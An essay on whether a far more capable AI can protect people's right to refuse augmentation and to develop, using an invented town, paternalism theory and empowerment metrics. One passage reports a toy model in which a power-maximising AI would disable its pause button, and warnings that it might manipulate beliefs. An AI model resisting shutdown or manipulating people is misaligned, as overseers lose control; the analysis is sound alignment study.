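# Can a stronger agent protect a weaker one's development without forcing augmentation or freezing growth?

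## The question and the concepts it uses

A capability asymmetry is a lasting gap in ability between two agents, wide enough that one can foresee, shape or override the other's choices. Philosophers have long asked what the abler agent owes the less able one, mostly in relationships between parents and children, doctors and patients, or governments and citizens. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises a new form of this question because the abler agent might be a machine and the less able ones might be all human beings.

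The question concerns two rights claimed for the weaker side. The right to refuse augmentation means that nobody may raise a person's abilities by altering their body or mind without valid consent, or penalise them for refusing. The right to develop means that nobody may close off a person's standing ability to gain new abilities and aims through their own activity. Growth is frozen when someone closes off that ability by prohibition, by isolation or by doing everything for the person. A very capable agent that means well can find reasons to infringe both rights.

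This worry predates the technology. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about an early mobile robot, Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, on what might follow once computers had control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky also expected a machine with an average person's general intelligence within three to eight years, which was badly wrong. He also said that switching off a system that runs a country's whole economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply, a remark that has aged better.

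In *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights*, Livingston and Risse (2019) asked what machines would owe humans and what humans would owe superintelligent machines, while granting that experts dispute whether superintelligence is feasible. Most later writers discussed the duties of humans. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) reviewed the ethics literature and found very few authors, if any, who consider how a superintelligence would regard people.

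The size of the gap today depends on the task. A program can play Go better than any human, as the systems Livingston and Risse cited already did, and still be useless in a hospital. A gap across nearly everything a person decides is still a forecast. Van Belle, writing in July 2026, treats superintelligence as a hypothesis and cites odds of 20% to 80% that sentient general AI, though not necessarily superintelligence, will emerge in the next few decades. The question also arises with narrower gaps, since a system that outclasses people only in medicine raises it for patients.

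### Four requirements and a town

The problem comes down to three duties and one fact about the situation.

1. Refusal: the stronger agent augments no one without valid consent and punishes no one for declining.
2. Development: the stronger agent does not close off the weaker one's capacity to develop.
3. Care: the stronger agent prevents grave harm when it easily can.
4. Asymmetry: the stronger agent can foresee and shape the weaker one's choices.

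Wexcombe is an invented town whose six thousand residents have declined the neural implants that most people in the region now carry. An AI runs the hospital, the school and the market. It diagnoses and prescribes, plans lessons and marks work, matches buyers with sellers and grants credit. Its goals include the residents' welfare. It can predict most of what they will choose next week, and which wording would change their minds.

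Three residents pose difficulties for the AI. Edda, a retired roofer, refuses an operation that would almost certainly save her life. Tomas, who is fourteen, is slow at geometry but would master it in an afternoon with an implant. Ruth, a baker, wants a loan for a second shop, but the AI expects that the shop would fail within a year and she would lose her house.

Any two of the requirements are easy to meet together, so long as the AI may neglect the others.

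| Pair | How the AI could meet it in Wexcombe | What gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and Development | It shuts itself down and leaves the residents to run their own affairs | Care, and Asymmetry with it |
| Refusal and Care | It implants no one and manages every risk for them | Development |
| Refusal and Asymmetry | It keeps all its foresight and forces no implant on anyone | Care, if it stands by while Ruth loses her house |
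| Development and Care | It implants everyone, willing or not, so that they keep growing and can look after themselves | Refusal |
| Development and Asymmetry | It leaves every path open and lets people fall | Care |
| Care and Asymmetry | It acts as a custodian whose foresight makes protection cheap | Development, and Refusal if implants make people safer |

Combining all four is hard because Asymmetry changes how much the duties require. Care covers only grave harm, and only when prevention is easy, but what is easy depends on ability. A neighbour who suspects that Ruth's second shop will fail can do little about it, whereas the AI knows a year ahead and can stop her by refusing a loan. The better the forecaster, the more harms fall under the duty. If the AI prevents them all, the residents no longer make decisions with much at stake. If people gain abilities largely by making such decisions,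 the residents' development then slows and may stop.

The AI has three obvious options. It could make the residents abler, so that they need less protection, but the quick way to do that is the implant they have declined. It could step back and let mistakes happen, which is harmless with geometry homework but very hard to defend with Edda's operation. Or it could persuade them to accept the implant. But because the AI can foresee which wording will make them agree, it could get them to agree to almost anything, and such agreement may not be valid consent.

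Keeping quiet does not solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* reports that Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler defend "nudges", which change how options are presented but leave the options in place. They argue that any arrangement of options makes some choices more likely than others, so somebody has to settle on an arrangement. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level does not know who will take it, but the AI in Wexcombe would know what each resident would choose under every possible layout.

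These requirements don't contradict each other. Care concerns only grave harm, and Development forbids closing growth off but not slowing it down. For instance, the AI might lend Ruth enough to fail without losing her house. It is harder to tell how much room the requirements leave and whether a stronger agent would stay within it for long.

### Autonomy, paternalism and augmentation

Autonomy is self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation or other distorting forces. Most accounts set conditions of competency and authenticity. Competency conditions include rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions require that the desires a person acts on be their own, which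 usually means that the person would endorse them on reflection.

This makes autonomy different from freedom, which concerns the ability to act. The people of Wexcombe could have every option open to them, and their autonomy could still be in doubt if the AI's choice of words has produced their desires. Reflection may not settle the doubt. Critics of the reflective test point out that whoever shaped a desire may also have shaped the judgement that endorses it, and that the same problem arises for any further judgement about that judgement. Some philosophers therefore look at how a person came to have a desire. That test is demanding for Tomas, because the AI has been his teacher since he was five.

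Another dispute is over whether people who freely give up their independence are still autonomous. Suppose the residents think carefully, without being manipulated, and decide to hand all their decisions to the AI. Some philosophers say the residents have lost their autonomy, even though they chose freely. Others object that this makes "autonomous" a label for ways of life the theorist approves of. If the objection is right, a town could autonomously choose stagnation, and a stronger agent would need a reason other than respect for autonomy to keep the town's future open.

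The Stanford entry also distinguishes basic from ideal autonomy. People have basic autonomy if they can answer for what they do, act independently and speak for themselves, while ideal autonomy is a goal that perhaps nobody reaches. Basic autonomy is the status that protects people from unchecked paternalism, and any plausible account grants it to most adults. A superintelligence might find that every human falls far short of the ideal, but that alone would not cancel anyone's right to refuse. Accepting help does not cancel that right either, and having a good hospital does not make Edda less autonomous. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, points to Joel Anderson's idea of social "scaffolding", which holds that the built environment and technology can support the capabilities that make up autonomous living.

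Paternalism means interfering with people's choices, or substituting one's own judgement for theirs, for their own good. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's analysis, one party acts paternalistically towards another when the act interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, the other has not consented, and the only motive is a belief that the act will promote the other's welfare, interests or values. People who don't know that anything is happening have not consented, so steering that nobody notices can be paternalistic. Care that someone has consented to is not paternalistic, so if Ruth asks the AI to stop her from borrowing too much, it may do so.

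Soft paternalists accept interference only where a choice may not be voluntary or informed. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) says the action must be one that the person did not choose "in a substantially voluntary way". John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because he speaks another language, a soft paternalist will hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and must let him go if he does. A hard paternalist will sometimes stop him even if he knows. In the hospital, a soft paternalist would have the AI make sure that Edda understands her prognosis and then accept her answer.

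A second distinction, between weak and strong paternalism, bears more on Asymmetry. Weak paternalists interfere only when people choose means that would defeat their own ends. Strong paternalists will also override ends they think mistaken. Between people of similar ability, weak paternalism permits only occasional interference, such as requiring seatbelts for those who already prefer safety to convenience. But an agent that forecasts far better than any human will find mistakes about means in much of what people do, so under weak paternalism it could run most of Ruth's life without questioning her values. Whether superior ability lowers anyone's competence, the level at which a person's own choice settles the matter, is a separate question.

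Augmentation is a change to an agent's body or mind, or a permanent coupling to a machine, that raises the agent's abilities above their present level. Most of the literature uses the word "enhancement" and contrasts it with therapy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the standard definition of enhancement as a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what is needed to restore or sustain health. Whether an intervention counts as therapy or enhancement depends on its use, so ankle-strengthening surgery is therapy for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win.

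In *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, Bostrom and Roache (2008) doubt that the distinction between therapy and enhancement matters morally. If a treatment gives an eighty-year-old the stamina and eyesight he had in his twenties, either label seems natural. In another case, a disease lowers a woman's cognitive ability from two standard deviations above average to one above. Curing her is therapy even though she is already above average, while raising another person from two deviations below average to one below is enhancement even though he stays below average.

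The line between cure and augmentation is somewhat clearer when the baseline is the person's own level before falling ill. A cure restores that level, and an augmentation exceeds it. But a person blind from birth has no earlier level to compare with, so the line blurs again. The right to refuse depends little on where the line falls, since a competent adult may decline therapy as well as augmentation.

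The border between enhancement and ordinary tools matters more. In *Smart Policy*, Bostrom (2008) defined cognitive enhancement to include improvements in external information processing systems as well as internal ones. By that definition, the people of Wexcombe have been enhancing themselves ever since the AI arrived, and their refusal of implants is only a preference about hardware. Bostrom and Roache recognize that glasses, software that enlarges text and a personal assistant who does the paperwork would then all count as enhancements, and the concept would be no narrower than technology in general. To avoid this, one must require that an intervention be internal, and then explain why being internal matters morally.

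One explanation is that people can put a tool down and judge it without its influence, while an implant may change how they judge. This explanation works well for glasses but less well for an AI that runs the only hospital in Wexcombe, because nobody there can stop relying on it in practice. Dependency, the need for another's continuing help to do what one does, can be as strong with a tool as with an implant.

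### The relations that writers reason from

Nobody has lived under a superintelligence, so writers on the subject reason by analogy. Van Belle lists parents and children, humans and other animals, aliens and humans, and augmented and ordinary humans as partial analogies. Guardianship and the treatment of isolated peoples are also useful comparisons.

The relationship between parents and children is the closest match on Development. A good parent restrains a child now so that the adult will have an open future, and young children's lack of autonomy invites such care. Mill put the burden of proof on those who resist paternalism towards a child, but reversed it for adults of sound mind. Parental restraints end because the child grows up to be the parent's equal. Residents who decline implants may never become the AI's equals, so an AI that modelled itself on a parent would have no set point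 at which to stop restraining them. It may also lack a parent's affection. Van Belle lists preference for one's own bloodline among the principles a superintelligence might hold, but gives it low confidence.

A guardian acts for an adult who cannot make certain decisions. Guardianship resembles the arrangement in Wexcombe in that both sides are adults and the gap in ability may be permanent. But a ward has a guardian because he falls below a standard that most adults meet, whereas Edda and Ruth meet it easily and fall short only by comparison with a machine. Guardians also answer to courts, whose judges are at least as able as the guardian and can understand what he did. Wexcombe has no such court, unless it turns to a second AI.

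The case of a state and an isolated people is the closest to Refusal. A whole community declines what a more powerful society has to offer, and the state must decide whether to keep outsiders away even when it could cure a disease. The gap between the two societies is in technology, numbers and immunity to infection. Their members have the same native abilities, and a child from either could grow up in the other. The state can also withdraw and leave the people with a working way of life, whereas the hospital in Wexcombe would close if the AI withdrew.

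Minsky's comparison to owners and pets matches the size of the gap between the agents better than any human relation does. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects that the pets of kind owners are still pets, which is an argument about freedom. The comparison also fits poorly when it comes to growth. People who protect animals mostly try to spare them suffering, which amounts to Care without the other duties. Feeding a dog and keeping it safe for its whole life does not usually close off anything it would have become, but the same treatment could close off a great deal for Tomas.

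## What it means to have a capacity to develop

An agent that promises to look after Tomas, the fourteen-year-old in Wexcombe who is slow at geometry, could be promising to protect any of four things. The first is his welfare, which the agent protects by keeping him healthy and content. The second is his present options, meaning what he can bring about today with whatever help he has. The third is his present abilities, meaning what he can do himself. The fourth is his capacity to develop, and the right to develop covers only this one.

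Well-being, options, abilities and the capacity to develop usually go together, but a person can have some without the others. A sedated patient may feel fine and have no options. A man with a large staff has plenty of options but may be unable to cook for himself. A pianist whose brain injury stops her from forming new memories might still play every piece she knew but never learn another. A newborn baby has hardly any options or abilities but an enormous capacity to develop, so an agent that looked only at what people can do now would find almost nothing in the baby to protect.

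Protecting one of the four can also damage another. Tomas learns geometry partly by making mistakes, which he dislikes, so an AI that protected only his mood would do his homework for him. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed three different things for a protector to track instead: an open future, a set of capabilities, and a number of bits.

### An open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg introduced "the child's right to an open future" in a 1980 paper. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains how he divided up children's rights. Dependency rights are claims to food, clothing, shelter, care and protection. Rights-in-trust are the autonomy rights of the future adult, which a trustee holds for the child until she grows up. Other people can violate these rights long before she can use them. In Feinberg's example, someone who cuts off a baby's legs has already violated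 her right to walk. The trustee guards such rights against parents, and partly against the child herself.

This explains how someone can wrong Tomas by closing off a future he doesn't yet want. He might happily give up geometry at fourteen and then want to be a surveyor at thirty.

The standard objection is that no upbringing keeps every option open. Feinberg wanted courts to send children into adulthood with as many opportunities as possible, but childhood is short and many options exclude each other. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day gives up her chance of becoming an Olympic gymnast. If her parents let her try a little of everything, she loses both careers, because both require early, heavy commitment. Nobody can grow up both inside a devout household and outside one. People also don't agree on how to count options, such as whether each musical instrument is a separate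 one, so "as many as possible" has no definite meaning.

Feinberg answered that parents should mainly keep open the paths that suit the child's natural tendencies. That shortens the list, but it doesn't help much in Wexcombe, because after nine years of the AI's lessons, nobody can easily tell which of Tomas's tendencies are natural. And if "natural" excludes whatever a machine adds, the account rules out the implant by definition, without weighing the reasons for or against it.

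A weaker reading of the right is easier to defend. The trustee need not maximise options, but must not destroy the child's means of later acquiring those her upbringing left out. The violinist won't become an Olympic gymnast at twenty-five, but she can still take up gymnastics or law. If her parents had never taught her to read, they would have damaged nearly all her later choices. On this reading, the right protects her capacity to develop rather than a particular set of options. Some cases remain difficult because some things are much harder to learn after a certain age. People who first hear a language at thirty, for example, rarely come to speak it like natives.

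The two readings differ on augmentation. A trustee who counts options has a reason to fit Tomas with the implant now, since it would open careers to him, while one who protects his right to decide about his own brain as an adult has a reason to wait. Writers on genetics face a similar problem. *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* notes that people often invoke the right against cloning, genetic selection and genetic engineering, but still dispute how these would threaten it.

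The trust also ends when the child grows up. Edda and Ruth hold their own rights and may close off their own futures. The only part of Feinberg's account that still applies to them is that others may not close off those futures for them.

### Capabilities, and who writes the list

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capabilities approach as an alternative to judging lives by income or satisfaction. They ask what a person is actually able to do and be. Sen compared someone who fasts with someone who starves. Both go without food, but the one who fasts could eat. Sen and Nussbaum also distrust contentment as a measure, because people who have had few chances may stop wanting more. The residents of Wexcombe could report being very satisfied with an AI that had stopped them from learning anything.

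Nussbaum distinguished three levels of capability. Basic capabilities are the innate equipment from which the others develop. Internal capabilities are developed states of the person, such as being able to read or argue. Combined capabilities are internal capabilities together with the outside conditions for using them. Ruth's combined capability to run a second bakery includes both her skill with dough and accounts and the AI's willingness to lend her money. Roughly, combined capabilities correspond to present options, and internal capabilities to present abilities. Basic capabilities come closest to a capacity to develop, though an adult's capacity also depends on what she has learned since birth.

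Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, practical reason, affiliation, play and control over one's environment, and argued that a just society must bring everyone up to a threshold on each. Sen declined to endorse a fixed list. He thought people should select and weigh capabilities through public discussion, for the purpose at hand.

This dispute matters more when one agent is much stronger than the others. Without a list, the AI could neglect whichever capability is hardest to protect and point to gains elsewhere, so the residents have good reason to want a written list they can check. But a very capable guardian that enforced a list to the letter could hold a town to the idea of a good life behind it long after the residents' aims had changed. Nussbaum meant her list to be open to revision, which narrows the disagreement. But revision would presumably need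 public discussion, which the AI in Wexcombe could steer.

Computer scientists have a more practical reason to avoid lists. Heitzig and Potham (2026) draw on Sen in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, but they note that a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile and that a machine would need a deep grasp of meaning to apply it. They propose that the machine instead work out how many goals of any kind a person could attain, using a modified version of an older measure called empowerment.

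### Empowerment in bits

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a single quantity that any creature would benefit from increasing. Sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Players of the board game Othello do better, other things being equal, when they have more moves available. But counting moves is a crude measure, because several moves can have the same result and one move can have several possible results. They therefore used channel capacity, which in information theory is the most information a channel can carry from a sender to a receiver. They treated the agent's actions as the message sent and what the agent later senses as the signal received.

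Empowerment = max I(A; S), taken over all p(a)

A is a sequence of n actions, S is the state that the agent senses n steps later, and p(a) is a probability distribution over the possible sequences. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, the average number of bits that an observer who saw only S would learn about A:

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

The maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the action sequences, so it depends on the world and the agent's body, not on what the agent actually does. If each sequence leads to exactly one state, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different states the agent can reach.

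In one experiment, Klyubin and colleagues let a simulated agent on a square grid stay put or step into one of the four neighbouring cells. In the open, these five actions lead to five different cells, so one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. If one adds walls and puts the agent in a corner, two of the steps leave it in place, so it can reach only three cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Over two steps, the 25 possible action sequences lead to 13 cells in the open (3.70 bits) and 6 in the corner (2.58 bits).

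Now suppose the floor is so slippery that every action sends the agent to one of the five cells at random. The agent could still end up in any of them, but its empowerment is zero because its choice doesn't affect where it lands. This makes empowerment a better guide to freedom than a count of possible outcomes. If the AI always ensures that Ruth ends up with one shop whatever she decides, she has no empowerment over how many shops she has.

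The measure counts only effects the agent can perceive. A neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never sense the result, you won't know you have this control. Likewise, an option that only the AI can see adds nothing to Ruth's empowerment until somebody tells her.

Klyubin and colleagues describe two ways for an agent to raise its empowerment. It can move to a part of the world where its actions make more difference, or it can modify its own sensors and actuators, which is a form of augmentation. An assistant that only maximised Tomas's empowerment might therefore have as much reason to fit the implant as to teach him. A designer who wanted it to respect his refusal would have to add a separate rule.

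### Two helpers

Suppose Ruth can hire one of two AI services, Crane or Tutor, for her bakery. Crane deals with the suppliers, accounts and staff by itself. With its help she can carry out any of eight business plans, but if it leaves, she can carry out only two. Tutor works alongside her and explains what it is doing. With its help she can carry out any of four plans, and she can still carry out four after it leaves. Assume that any plan she can carry out will succeed if she chooses it.

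| Helper | Ruth's empowerment while it stays | Ruth's empowerment after it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Crane | log₂ 8 = 3 bits | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Tutor | log₂ 4 = 2 bits | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |

Crane gives Ruth one more bit of present empowerment than Tutor does, which means twice as many outcomes. On Feinberg's account, if Ruth were a child, her trustee would ask what she could do as an adult and would choose Tutor unless Crane were sure to be around then. A capabilities theorist would care more about which plans Ruth has than how many. If neither of the two plans she would have left after Crane's departure would earn her a living, Tutor is the better choice even while Crane works perfectly, because the skills she has developed herself are so limited. Someone who cared only about her welfare would pick Crane if it never failed and Tutor couldn't help her with the most profitable plan.

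Tutor is the better choice if Crane is likely enough to leave, but the threshold depends on the measure. Let p be the chance that Crane has gone by the time Ruth needs it. With Crane, her expected number of outcomes is 8(1 − p) + 2p, which is below Tutor's 4 once p exceeds 2/3. Her expected empowerment is 3(1 − p) + p bits, which is below Tutor's 2 once p exceeds 1/2. Heitzig and Potham also assign log₂ k bits to a person who can attain any of k goals for certain, but their formula penalises low power more than it rewards high power. With their aversion parameters all set to 1, Tutor is better once p exceeds 1/3.

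Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers make the machine assume some rate at which it will stop working, which should discourage it from making people depend on it. So a designer can account for dependency, but has to decide how much weight to give it.

Growth is harder to include in the measure. Two versions of Tutor could both leave Ruth with four plans, one by drilling her in those four by rote and the other by teaching her to read a balance sheet, so that she could work out a fifth plan next year and a sixth the year after. Ruth has 2 bits with either version, both while Tutor stays and after it leaves. The measure doesn't capture the difference because it counts what Ruth can reach with the actions she has now, and learning gives her new actions.

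A longer horizon would help in principle. If the description of the world includes Ruth's skills and the horizon runs for years, the action sequences open to her include practising for a year and then carrying out the fifth plan. But somebody would need a good model of how Ruth learns, and experiments with assistants have used horizons as short as three moves. New aims would also be hard to capture. Ruth might lose interest in bread and come to care about teaching. That change could be an important part of her development without adding to the states she can reach.

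*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer to describing a capacity to develop. It defines an agent's empowerment as the number of skills the agent can execute from a given state, so maximising empowerment means seeking good starting points for many skills. Its agents learned to build a house in the game Crafter. However, this definition still counts only skills the agent can already execute, and it concerns the agent's own empowerment, not that of a person it is helping.

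### Assistants trained to empower people

Developers can train an assistant to please its users, but *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, warns that optimising for short-term satisfaction may undermine users' long-term empowerment. Another common method is to infer what someone wants from her behaviour and help her get it, which fails when the inference is wrong. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment does not need to guess her goals. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) compare such an assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions instead of choosing the best outcome for her.

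Nobody can compute empowerment exactly except in small worlds. An earlier method, AvE (Yuqing Du and colleagues, 2020), simulated random behaviour and measured how widely the end states varied. Myers and colleagues instead estimated what they call effective empowerment, which is how much the person's actual behaviour influences later states, rather than the most that any behaviour could influence them.

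Their method trains two predictors of the future. One uses the situation, the assistant's action and the person's action, and the other uses the same inputs without the person's action. Both learn to distinguish the state that actually came later from mismatched ones. If knowing the person's action makes the true future much easier to identify, her action mattered. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two predictors.

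Myers and colleagues tried this with simulated people in two settings. In the first, a person walks across a grid to a goal while the assistant moves blocks. With two blocks, the new method ended up level with AvE, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, it did clearly better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The second setting was Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The scores were as follows:

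| Kitchen layout | New method | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The new method scored highest in all three kitchens, but the methods it was compared with were weak. The random assistant beat AvE in all three kitchens and reward inference in two, and the new method beat the random assistant by between 21% and 40%. The scores measure only how well the pair did together. The study did not test what the simulated cook could do after the assistant left, which is what experiments on AI-assisted learning examine.

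Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a minimum for the average reward a person obtains. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world. Real goals aren't, and this can cause problems. In their example, having a child leaves a family with fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that obstructs them from having a child.

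*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a machine that maximised a person's empowerment would block all her goals. She has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. Under one policy, the machine blocks all four goals but gives her a board with seven working switches. At each step she can flip one switch or leave them all alone, so she has eight choices per step, which gives her 9 bits of empowerment over three steps. Under the other policy, the machine freezes the board and lets her attain whichever goal she likes, which gives her only 3.70 bits. Adding switches would widen the gap without limit.

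That example was designed to go wrong, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was somebody's possible goal. In these situations, empowerment was only loosely correlated with a score based on attaining goals (rank correlation 0.58).

For Heitzig and Potham, the remedy is to put goals into the measure. For each goal g that a person might have, the machine estimates C(g), the chance that she would attain it if she tried, discounted for delay. It uses a model of how people really behave, mistakes included. Her power is then

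power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all her possible goals and ζ is a number above 1 that gives extra weight to reliable ones. With ζ = 2, a person who can attain either of two goals for certain has 1 bit. A person with four possible goals and a 50% chance at each has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The switches would add nothing, since no goal depends on them.

Heitzig and Potham work out what a machine with this objective would do in several toy cases. It would limit the number of options it offers, because people choose badly from long lists. The best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks what suits her goal. With ζ = 2, this is about six options when β is 2 and nineteen when β is 3. The machine might therefore offer a poor chooser fewer options, which would help her now without teaching her to choose better. But Heitzig and Potham also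 note that if β can vary with circumstances, the machine has a reason to seek circumstances in which people choose better. This is the closest their formula comes to rewarding growth, though a rise in β counts the same whether the person achieves it through lessons or an implant.

In another toy case, a person can pause the machine. She has 100 bits of power while it runs and 90 while it is paused. The machine will leave the pause button working only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven. The more power she would lose during a pause, the stronger its reason to disable the button. People who depended heavily on such a machine would therefore have more trouble pausing it, much as Minsky feared for a country with a computer running its economy.

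All this is theoretical, including the expectation that the machine would teach people useful skills, which Heitzig and Potham call an intuition. Their earlier *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) includes a learning experiment on a grid, and it too warns that such a machine might manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to be paused. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea of empowerment to a language model that suggests the next lines of a Python program while a person writes it.

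### When one person's gain is another's loss

In most of this work, the assistant serves one person and no one else is present. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They generated 400 five-by-five grids in which a user and a bystander each walk to their own goals while an assistant moves boxes for the user. They compared the bystander's empowerment, measured three moves ahead, with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander had less empowerment than with a random assistant, for assistants trained to maximise the user's empowerment and for those trained to infer the user's goal.

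| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

These percentages count any loss, however small, and simulated walkers on tiny grids are much simpler than people in a town, but the causes of the losses are still instructive. In one layout the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left him there because freeing him never benefited the user. The assistants that inferred goals often froze the bystander when he came near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated his movements as noise, whereas the empowerment maximisers had already allowed for him to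 move randomly and so had less to gain from stopping him.

One remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on 106 layouts in which the user's assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. They weighted the two people equally, and acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to favour.

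An AI that serves all of Wexcombe would have to settle those weights for six thousand people. Heitzig and Potham use a parameter ξ for how strongly the AI should avoid inequality. If everyone has 1 bit of power, no gain to 2^ξ − 1 or fewer other people, however large, can make up for taking one person's last bit. With ξ = 1 this protects a resident against the interests of one neighbour, and with ξ = 3 against those of seven. Protecting her against all 5,999 others would take a ξ of about 12.6, and the AI would then turn down any improvement for the rest of the town that took away her last bit.

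## The right to refuse augmentation, and when pressure becomes coercion

An AI that maximises people's empowerment needs a separate rule to make it respect a refusal. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several such rules, mostly for governments, employers and doctors.

### Four versions of the right

*On Neurorights* (Ienca, 2021) traces the idea of cognitive liberty to Wrye Sententia and Richard Glen Boire, who wrote about it in the early 2000s. Sententia used the term to mean the right to control one's own consciousness, and thought nearly every other freedom depended on it. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz later included both a right to alter one's mental states with neurotechnology and a right to refuse such use. Bublitz also included a duty to promote cognitive liberty, which goes some way towards a right to develop. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and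 neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) adopts only the right to refuse coercive uses for its analysis.

In Wesley Hohfeld's classification of legal rights, a person has a privilege to do something if she has no duty not to do it, a claim if someone else owes her a duty, and an immunity if others lack the power to change her rights. The right to use neurotechnology is mostly a privilege, but Edda's right to refuse it is a claim, because the AI has a duty to leave her brain alone. Her right should also be an immunity, since a claim that the AI could cancel whenever it saw a good reason would give her very little protection.

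Cognitive liberty covers the mind. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher associated with transhumanism (the movement that favours using technology to go beyond human limits), has defended a wider right called morphological freedom, the freedom to modify one's own body or leave it alone. It protects somebody who wants no change at all as much as somebody who wants wings. Sandberg bases it on people's rights over their own bodies and treats it as a negative right, so nobody has to pay for anyone else's modifications.

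Rights over the body don't fully explain what is wrong with unwanted changes to the mind. In *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, 2024), William Ratoff imagines someone using a magnetic device, more powerful than any real one, to give a sleeping opponent of vaccines a desire to be vaccinated. The man wakes up, gets the vaccine and is healthier for it. Suppose the device instead made his bowels move. Both acts interfere with his body without his consent, but the first seems worse, and Ratoff concludes that it also violates a separate right over the mind. He analyses this as the right to form attitudes in the light of reasons. Under this right, other people may offer unsolicited arguments, but they may not use subliminal messages, drugs or surgery to change someone's mind without his consent.

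This analysis may not cover every kind of augmentation. Suppose the AI improved Tomas's working memory overnight with a magnetic field, without changing any of his beliefs or desires. He would still form his attitudes in the light of reasons, perhaps better than before. He could object to what the AI did to his body, or appeal to the broader right against significant interference with one's mind, which is how most writers describe mental autonomy. But he would have trouble objecting on Ratoff's narrower ground.

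Dall'Agnol (2020), in *Human and nonhuman rights*, defends both a claim to become posthuman, for instance by uploading one's mind into a machine, and an entitlement to remain human. Both depend on being a person, not on species membership, and the claim to change holds only if whoever changes remains a person. He bases the entitlement to remain human on the fact that people reasonably disagree about the deepest questions. Someone who believes that God made humans in his image may decline to alter that image, provided she respects those who disagree. Even an all-powerful world state would be wrong to force anyone to become posthuman or to remain human. Dall'Agnol also holds that posthumans would have no higher moral status than humans, even if they were much more intelligent.

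All four versions forbid others to change a person against her will, but they don't settle how hard it may become for her to stay as she is. This is a problem for any right that covers both augmenting and refusing, because the more people augment, the harder it may be for others to refuse.

### What the law protects

Patients can already refuse most treatment under general consent rules, which would also cover most implants. International law also protects freedom of thought, and the UN Human Rights Committee has said that states may not limit it at all. Lawyers disagree about whether neurotechnology requires further legal protection. Inglese and Lavazza (2021) report in *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want ...* that some think the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights is enough.

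Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require that scientific and technological development respect people's "physical and psychological integrity", and that the law especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini (2023) quote the new wording in *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation*. The amendment leaves the conditions for using neurotechnology on people to ordinary legislation, and a bill on the subject was still before the Chamber of Deputies in July 2023. The version the Senate approved in December 2020 included fair access to technologies that enhance mental abilities and a right to control any device connected to one's brain. But by 2023, according to Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini, the bill had no specific article on access to enhancement.

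Chilean voters rejected a replacement constitution in December 2023, so the amendment survived. Chile's Supreme Court had already relied on it that August, when it ordered the headset company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. That case was about privacy, not refusing a device.

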